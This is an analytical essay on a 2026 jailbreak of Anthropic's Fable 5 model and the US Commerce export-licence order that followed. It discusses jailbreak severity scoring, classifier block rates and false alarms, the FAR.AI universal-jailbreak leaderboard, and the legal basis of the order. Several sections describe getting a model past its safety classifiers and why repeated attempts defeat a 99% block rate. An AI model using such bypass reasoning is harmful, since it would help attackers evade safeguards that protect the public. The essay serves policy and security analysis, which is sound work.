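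The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. In June, Anthropic wrote that the technique involved only routine defensive work, but in July it listed exploit development as high-risk and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic can still argue that the demonstration is trivial because Haiku 4.5 can reproduce it, and that high-risk activities are part of security professionals' daily work. But by Anthropic's own list, the demonstration was probably outside the margin.

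It's also unclear how much a breach of the margin reveals about the core, the behaviour that the classifiers most need to stop. A disguise that gets a mild request past a classifier might also work for a harmful one, but harmful requests usually contain more signs of harm, which give the classifier more evidence. Testing the technique on requests of increasing severity would show how far it works.

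Later tests of Fable's safeguards were reassuring. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how the research non-profit FAR.AI compared four frontier models by attacking them under the same conditions. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as cybersecurity.

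FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and presented the test as a minimum standard. It published the results in late July, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's classifiers, so the results don't show how well the June version would have resisted these attacks.

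### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It conceded that the classifier also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, at least for this technique, but right that a fix would hinder defenders somewhat.

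A 99% block rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic's monitoring should pick up a long run of blocked requests. The 99% figure also applies to the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new variations.

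Anthropic claimed only that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's essay, overstates this outside confirmation by crediting CAISI with independently verifying the 99% figure.

Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of those. It then blocks 990 harmful requests and misses 10. The number of innocent requests it blocks depends on its false-alarm rate:

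| False-alarm rate (hypothetical) | Innocent requests blocked per day | Share of all blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1% | 99,990 | 1% |
| 2% | 199,980 | 0.5% |

Even if a classifier wrongly blocks only 0.1% of innocent requests, ten of every eleven blocked requests are innocent, because innocent requests are so much more common than malicious ones. A programmer who sends 200 innocent requests a day would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that day at this rate, and about an 87% chance at a 1% rate. A slightly stricter classifier can therefore be very noticeable to ordinary users while stopping few additional attacks. The Resilient Cyber essay describes setting off Fable's classifier just by asking the model for recent research on jailbreaks.

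Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, so programmers lose some quality but still get an answer. This makes the fix look rather odd, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit. Unless Opus's own safeguards intervene, a user whose request Fable blocks could get much the same help from Opus. The new classifier may have been necessary to settle the dispute with the government, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, it did little to make attackers less capable.

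### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that people had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Software security has had one for years in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In its 30 June post, Anthropic proposed something similar for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It suggested four criteria:

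- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve skill, but Anthropic's July draft ties them to different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking. It is highest when the output would speed up even an expert, and falls if the model produces many wrong answers that an expert has to sort through. Ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting AI models, and assumes that the attacker already has the technique.

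Under the July draft, a scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. For other jailbreaks, scorers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a single very dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

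In Anthropic's examples of these rules, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4, and a simple database attack taken from common tutorials would be CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Anthropic also scored the same imaginary jailbreak at different dates, using Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have helped an attacker a great deal, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it then, but it would give an attacker no help today because every scanner detects the flaw.

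The Frontier Model Forum has since released a related scale called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Version 1.0 is a draft open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

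The Forum uses the same four criteria under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and discovery as likelihood, then combines the two into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most weight in that rating and limits how much the other scores can change it. The Forum says a score of 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle such cases through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

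### Scoring Amazon's finding

The table applies the Forum's scale to Amazon's finding and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak. In the hypothetical case, someone posts a prompt online that works on the first try and gives any Fable user close to the level of help Mythos 5 gives with finding flaws, building exploits and writing malware. The scores are illustrative, not official ratings.

| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Amazon's finding | Hypothetical universal jailbreak |
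|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards | 0, or arguably 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 0 to 2 | 3 |
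| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 to 3 on 12 June, 3 soon afterwards | 3 |

The universal jailbreak scores the maximum and would presumably rate as critical. The UK's AI Security Institute found such a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, but no export order is known to have followed.

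The severity score for Amazon's finding depends mostly on capability gain. A scorer who looks at what the researchers obtained will score capability gain 0, because other models produced the same results. Another scorer might consider what an attacker could get by using the technique on harder code, and score it 1 until somebody has checked. Under Anthropic's July rules, the first scorer stops at CJS-0. The second goes on to the other criteria and, at the high end of the table, reaches a total of 8 out of 12 on the Forum's scale, although a low capability gain would still hold down the final rating. Both approaches are reasonable, and the scorers could settle the disagreement by trying the technique on code whose flaws the weaker models can't find.

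Scorers could also disagree about ease of deployment, depending on where they think the jailbreak ends. Getting Fable to reveal the flaws was simple, which suggests a score of 2, but producing the scripts took skilled people several manual steps, which suggests 0 or 1.

Under Anthropic's July draft, a technique scores 0 for discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and 3 if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. On 12 June the technique was in a private report, which would suggest a 0, but it was arguably easy enough to find to deserve a 3. By 15 June it deserved a 3 either way, because Moussouris had described it in a blog post meant to show that the finding was harmless, and Fortune had put it in a headline.

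Her claim that nobody could fix the behaviour has a similar effect. She offered it as a reason to leave the model alone, but the July draft lets scorers move a jailbreak up a level if it has no quick fix. Her argument works only if the capability gain is zero, in which case nothing needs fixing.

Scorers could disagree even about the universal jailbreak, because the two ends of the Forum's capability gain scale use different comparisons. According to Tom's Hardware, a score of 0 depends on how the jailbroken model compares with other tools, while a score of 3 depends on how it compares with the same model without safeguards. Once a freely available model can match an unguarded Mythos, a complete jailbreak of Fable would qualify for both scores. The Forum's emphasis on uplift suggests that 0 is the right score, but officials who think like Sacks would probably choose 3.

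Scores like these are most useful for deciding which findings need attention first. The Resilient Cyber essay warns against using them for more than that, because CVSS scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer uses CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, and instead uses a decision procedure that considers these factors. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, but the four criteria would give both the same score.

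The essay also questions whether the companies that build the models should own the scale, and the Forum's version doesn't remove that problem. In June, Anthropic would have been scoring a flaw in its own product. CAISI is better placed to score findings because it doesn't sell models, but it would need the full evidence, not just a verbal account.

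## How Commerce turned the report into an export licence requirement

Commerce could act on Amazon's finding without scoring it first. To require a licence, the department needed an item that export law covers, a transaction that counts as an export, and a legal ground for restricting that transaction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed all three in his 12 June letter to Anthropic, and lawyers have since questioned each claim.

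Reuters saw a copy of the letter on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day, according to the Harvard Law Review.

### What Lutnick demanded

Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg quoted this requirement in an article that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user within a foreign country. Lutnick also included deemed exports, so the requirement also applied inside the United States.

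He named the controlled items as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not limit the requirement to dangerous kinds of answers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The legal definition of "foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents, and includes organisations incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", which is slightly too broad because that term includes green card holders. Under the letter, a French engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable, but one on a temporary work visa could not have, even if she worked for Anthropic.

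An individually validated licence approves specific exports described by the applicant, which suits a company shipping machines to a known buyer. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and it could hardly have applied for a licence for each foreign user. So although Lutnick explained how to apply, the requirement worked as a ban. It would last until further notice, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

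Lutnick's letter stated the conclusion that the regulation requires but left out the facts behind it. Reuters reported that he had warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. The phrase appears in an earlier version of the Reuters story, published by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic therefore could not learn from the letter what it had to fix.

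### Why everyone lost access

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic did not know which of its users were American. It can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States and did not cover Americans abroad.

Users' nationality is harder still to establish on business accounts. Anthropic may know which company pays for an account without knowing who there types the requests, and some customers build Claude into products for their own users. Nobody could check hundreds of millions of passports in one evening. Anthropic could have asked people to declare their nationality, but a false answer might have exposed the company to the penalties in the letter.

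The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka blames this partly on Anthropic's concern for privacy. The company did not collect nationality data, so it could not apply the order selectively. It has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). If Commerce sends another such letter, Anthropic may be able to cut off only foreigners, which would disrupt Americans less and probably cause less of an outcry in the United States.

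### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), according to Mayer Brown (2026).

To send an "is-informed" letter under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must find an unacceptable risk that an item subject to the EAR will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user in one of the listed countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS doesn't have to invite comments. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that is-informed letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

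A private report could supply some of the evidence for this finding, because the finding concerns risk, not who noticed it. Amazon's report could show that a user might get past Fable's safeguards, but not that the user was likely to be a Chinese or Russian intelligence service. Officials would have needed information about who was using the models, or trying to, to show that. They may have had some, since they suspected a South Korean telecommunications company of ties to China and reportedly believed that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. But nobody has shown that they relied on this information. Mayer Brown, which is critical of the order in other respects, thought the risk finding had a factual basis in what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities.

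At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny them. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that officials had relied on their own assessment of the risk of letting the model spread. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

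Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times's report that agencies within Commerce had tested Fable and approved it days before the launch. CAISI might have reassessed the model in the day or so after Jassy's call, but no published account describes such a test. Or Kessler may have meant the earlier tests. Those could have shown officials what the model could do without its safeguards, and Amazon's report then suggested that the safeguards might fail. Together they would make a stronger case than either would alone. If so, the private report influenced the decision much more than Kessler's answer implies.

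Section 4817(b)(1) allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. A jailbreak is nearly irrelevant to the finding that this section requires. If Mythos-class models are essential to national security, their capabilities make them so, and this would be true even if Fable's safeguards were perfect. Capability tests, such as those that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute run, would be better evidence.

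The section has a more demanding procedure, which requires Commerce to control technologies that several agencies have jointly identified through a process that includes public comment. But one interim control it gives as an example is informing a person that an export needs a licence. Commerce can argue from this that Congress expected it to act by letter. Its critics can answer that a letter still has to concern a technology the agencies have already identified.

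Lutnick may have cited both sections because neither alone offers both speed and broad coverage. Commerce can use section 744.22(b) overnight, but only for a short list of countries. Section 4817, which isn't limited to particular countries, requires a process that takes months. A court might not let the department combine the two sections to avoid both limits.

### Whether access is an export

Customers use Fable on Anthropic's servers, through either the company's apps or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software query the model.

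For years BIS treated arrangements like this as outside its authority. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that giving someone remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order in late June.

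In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release of technology, and that potential access isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user doesn't see the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model.

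Congress seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as legislators' judgement that BIS needs more authority. The bill is decent evidence that BIS lacked the power, but one chamber's vote can't settle what ECRA, a 2018 law, means, and legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

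The government's best reply depends on distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, it gradually acquires the technology through access, even though no file leaves Anthropic's servers. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, because it has warned that Chinese laboratories distil models in this way.

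But ordinary software poses a similar problem, and the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries. It might justify limits on heavy automated use by strangers, but it's a poor reason to cut off one programmer in Toronto who wants help with a bug.

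The government could also argue that the model's answers are the export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use items that the regulations cover, such as software for cyberattacks. Some of Fable's answers might meet that definition. This argument would avoid the dispute about release, because Anthropic plainly releases an answer to the person who asked for it.

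| What Commerce might treat as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty for Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives a copy, and foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for controlled information | Most answers contain nothing controlled, and Lutnick's letter doesn't mention answers |
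| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS's own position since 2009 that remote access is not an export |

Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so Commerce could use the argument about answers to justify a ban on all foreign access only if it also showed that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the controlled answers. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic ground. The Amazon finding matters to the legal case because a jailbreak might let some foreign users receive controlled answers that the safeguards would otherwise block.

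The details of the finding would then matter as much in court as they did to security experts. The regulations do not cover published information, and Amazon's researchers ran some of their tests on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, so a description of one of those flaws is unlikely to be controlled technology. Working exploit code might be, and in that case the report's single exploit demonstration would be more useful to Commerce than all the vulnerabilities it describes.

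But Lutnick did not make this argument in the letter. He named no controlled items that Fable's answers would help anyone develop. An answer nobody has asked for yet is also at most potential access, and BIS had already declined to count potential access as a release.

Commerce could not easily have handed the job to another department. The Treasury enforces sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

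### Whether a model is controlled technology

Even if access can be an export, Commerce also had to show that it controls the model. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time the department has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology is always information for making or using some other item, and the letter doesn't identify that item. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters can't have been referring to AI models like Claude.

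For exports abroad, Commerce can reasonably reply that section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, even software that isn't on the control list, so it would not need to prove that the model is technology. This reply doesn't help inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. The order is therefore weakest for a foreign student in Boston who uses Fable and strongest for a foreign employee of Anthropic who handles the weights.

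Anthropic might also have claimed the exception for published software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible way to avoid the licence requirement. By 12 June the company had been offering Fable to the public for three days. If letting a person query Fable releases the model to that person, as the government's theory holds, then Anthropic had already released it to everyone. Commerce could answer that software counts as published only if people are free to pass it on, and Fable's users had no copy to pass on. But that answer comes close to admitting that users never received the model. The exception would not cover Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public.

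BIS had already written one rule about AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule mostly concerned chip exports, but it also added to the control list the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not specify whether a model counts as technology, and it would not have applied to people who only query a model.

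The Trump administration never enforced this control. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review describe the rule as already rescinded by the time of the June order, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk it was odd that the administration was declining to enforce existing controls on models while introducing new ones by letter.

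The Diffusion Rule was in some ways the stricter measure, because it bound every developer above the threshold. But a developer could read it, use its training records to work out whether it was covered, and plan accordingly. In early June, no developer could have learned from the regulations that offering a chatbot to Canadians might require a licence.

### Worldwide reach and the missing process

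Commerce has often sent is-informed letters about chips, usually concerning specific buyers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person worldwide and relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that.

The government can reply that the regulation also covers diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through a permitted one. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore, or pretend to be in Germany. If Anthropic can't tell its users apart, an order that named only China and Russia would be easy to evade. This is a good argument for controlling accounts outside the listed countries, but it is less convincing for Anthropic's own foreign staff, whose identities the company knows. Rozenshtein warned that restricting them could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the fault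 that worried the government.

The order's breadth also undercut the administration's own programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said the order made the strategy behind that programme "no longer relevant to decision makers", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

Four members of the House of Representatives, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), which Liccardo's office published, they asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority allowed him to bypass it.

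They also asked Lutnick to state the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind it (red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses). They wanted him to name every agency, contractor and outside evaluator that had helped prepare those evaluations and reports. A full answer would have revealed what part Amazon's report played, and whether the five other companies that reportedly contacted officials had tested anything.

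The members also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. They asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had had a chance to see the facts and fix the problem before the order. They asked who would decide when access could be restored, and by what criteria. They requested a reply by 26 June and suggested a classified meeting if necessary.

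Kessler publicly answered some of these questions at the July hearing. His point that is-informed letters need no interagency sign-off is fair for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't address the section 4817 process, which is for identifying the technology first. He did not name any outside evaluator.

The executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, and Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to take part in its voluntary reviews. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. The letter did not contradict the executive order, because the disclaimer doesn't take away powers that Commerce holds under other laws. But developers can reasonably conclude from Kessler's remark that refusing to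 take part would be risky.

Kessler also said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could begin by identifying which technical features of a model worry it and publishing them under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then at least know in advance which models might need a licence.

Officials writing any such rule would have to answer the members' question about other models. The policy analyst Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two possible standards. Officials could restrict a model only if it materially expands what adversaries can already do, or they could restrict any model that has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, because a government can't take back a capability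 once it has spread. He also expects agencies to drift towards it because it is easier to administer. An agency applying the second standard has to test only one model, while an agency applying the first needs current knowledge of all the model's rivals. A private report like Amazon's, which showed what one model had done, fits the second standard much better.

### Free speech

A licence requirement for answering questions looks like a restriction on speech, and US courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to communicate. The argument is more complicated for software. Hoefer writes that the encryption disputes of the 1990s established that the government can control exports of code. Courts have still not settled when the First Amendment protects code as speech. Federal appeals courts openly disagree on this question, according to *Petition and Appendix* (2026), a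 petition that reached the Supreme Court in August.

Commerce would probably say that it was regulating what the models do rather than any message, and that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. Both points have merit, but Anthropic has those rights, and so do its American customers who work with foreigners. The order's breadth also weakens Commerce's position. Lutnick was concerned about military intelligence and cyberattacks, but his order also blocked unrelated uses, such as a student in Lyon asking Fable about Molière.

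Legion, a legal technology company that sued over the order, argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. IEEPA protects such materials, but Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which has no equivalent protection. The argument would have been easier to make against Treasury sanctions, which are usually issued under IEEPA.

Anthropic could also have argued that the order was retaliation. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The dispute continues in a separate case in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (Krumins and Ligon,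 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Lin's ruling makes it easier to imagine that the June order was retaliation, but it doesn't prove it. A different department issued that order and could cite a specific security report. Lin found that the Pentagon had no equivalent, and she saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. A court would want evidence of the motives of Lutnick and his colleagues, and Anthropic never asked a court to look for it.

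### The lawsuit

Legion, which builds tools for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). Lutnick was among the defendants. The company is based in the United States, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had put Fable at the centre of its development work, and it called the harm from losing the model "immediate, irreparable and existential".

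Legion was well placed to sue because it had Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly. Commerce therefore could not blame Legion's loss on Anthropic's decision to shut everything down, as it might have done with a wholly American customer.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced a serious obstacle, because ECRA exempts most of what Commerce does under it from that act, including its provisions for challenging agency decisions in court. Legion's better chance was probably to argue that Commerce had no power over remote access at all, since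 courts can sometimes still hear a claim that an agency has acted entirely outside its authority.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, Law360, 7 July 2026), so the judge never had to rule.

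Anthropic had the most direct grounds to sue over the order but chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in the same position consider negotiating too, since talks may bring faster and better results than litigation. This is probably sound advice for a company losing customers every day. But if developers keep following it, Commerce can keep sending such letters without a court ever deciding whether they are lawful.

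## How the controls were lifted, and what US developers agreed to report

Anthropic and the Commerce Department talked daily for two weeks after the 12 June order, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In a second letter on 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He addressed both letters to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Dario Amodei, whose manner on the phone had annoyed officials.

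### The two letters

In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that more than 100 US institutions could now use the model, including large companies and government agencies.

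The annex removed the practical problem that had forced the shutdown. The original order required Anthropic to know each user's nationality, which it couldn't check. Under the annex, it had to know only which organisation a user worked for. It already knew this for Mythos 5 because it gave the model only to selected partners. But Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so an approved organisation could still lose access.

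Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place for four more days. Meanwhile, his letters, read literally, allowed a French engineer at Anthropic to use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. This odd sequence makes more sense if officials were relying on different protections for each model. They could vet the users of Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was meant for the general public, so they had to trust its safeguards, which presumably took longer to test.

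Lutnick announced the 30 June withdrawal on X and cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In the published passages of both letters, he wrote about diversion and did not mention Amazon's jailbreak. That fits the legal ground he used on 12 June, which concerned foreign military intelligence. But other developers can't tell from those passages whether the new classifier, Anthropic's promises or something else persuaded him.

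He listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do. DW, citing a copy of the letter that Reuters saw, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) give them in nearly the same words:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these models and future ones;
- inform the government of malicious activity.

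Lutnick added that Commerce could impose a licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore keep its commitments and still face the requirement again, for example if someone found a new jailbreak. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm advises companies that depend on AI models to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to require suppliers to declare whether a model is under threat of such an order.

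### What Anthropic promised in public

On 30 June, Anthropic published its own list of commitments to the government. They overlap with the terms in Lutnick's letter but are more detailed, and Anthropic set no penalty for breaking them.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as reported | Anthropic's own post |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Detect and address security risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and let officials test the new safeguards |
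| New models | Work on protocols and standards for releases | Give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards |
| Reporting | Inform the government of malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, and share threat reports before publishing them |
| Research | No specific term reported | Provide staff and computing power for joint work |
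| If Anthropic falls short | Commerce may require licences again | No stated consequence |

Spencer Fane treats the post as giving the practical details behind the letter. That's plausible, since both came out on the same day after joint talks. But the full terms of the agreement are undisclosed, so it's unclear whether Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its post.

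The differences in wording matter for a finding like Amazon's. Lutnick asked for reports of malicious activity, and Amazon's researchers were not malicious. Anthropic's promise covers jailbreaks, but only "significant" ones, and Anthropic considered this one minor. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could receive the same report again and tell nobody in government, though that would be reckless after June. An agreed severity scale might eventually settle what counts as significant, but for now Anthropic decides that, as well as whether a new model advances capabilities enough for officials to see it early.

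Anthropic has strong reasons to be generous in these decisions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company has federal contracts to protect and recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Investors would worry about a company whose main products the government might switch off. These pressures probably push Anthropic to report problems more than the wording of its commitments does, but they could weaken after the listing.

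The commitments bind only Anthropic. Amazon, or any other private evaluator, can still choose whether to tell the government what it finds. Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. This would be fairer than a private deal with one company, and would also subject Anthropic's competitors to the burdens it had just accepted.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

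CAISI's agreements with developers let its own staff test models before and after release, so it doesn't have to wait for a company to report a problem. It can also work in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026).

A spokesperson described the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). So by that month five of the largest US developers had agreements with CAISI. This channel is the best established of the federal channels and was operating long before the June order.

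Private reports are still necessary alongside official testing. Government testers had spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found a way past them within days of the launch. New testers will usually try something the previous ones didn't. CAISI's agreements give it a model to examine, but they don't require anyone else to report what they find later.

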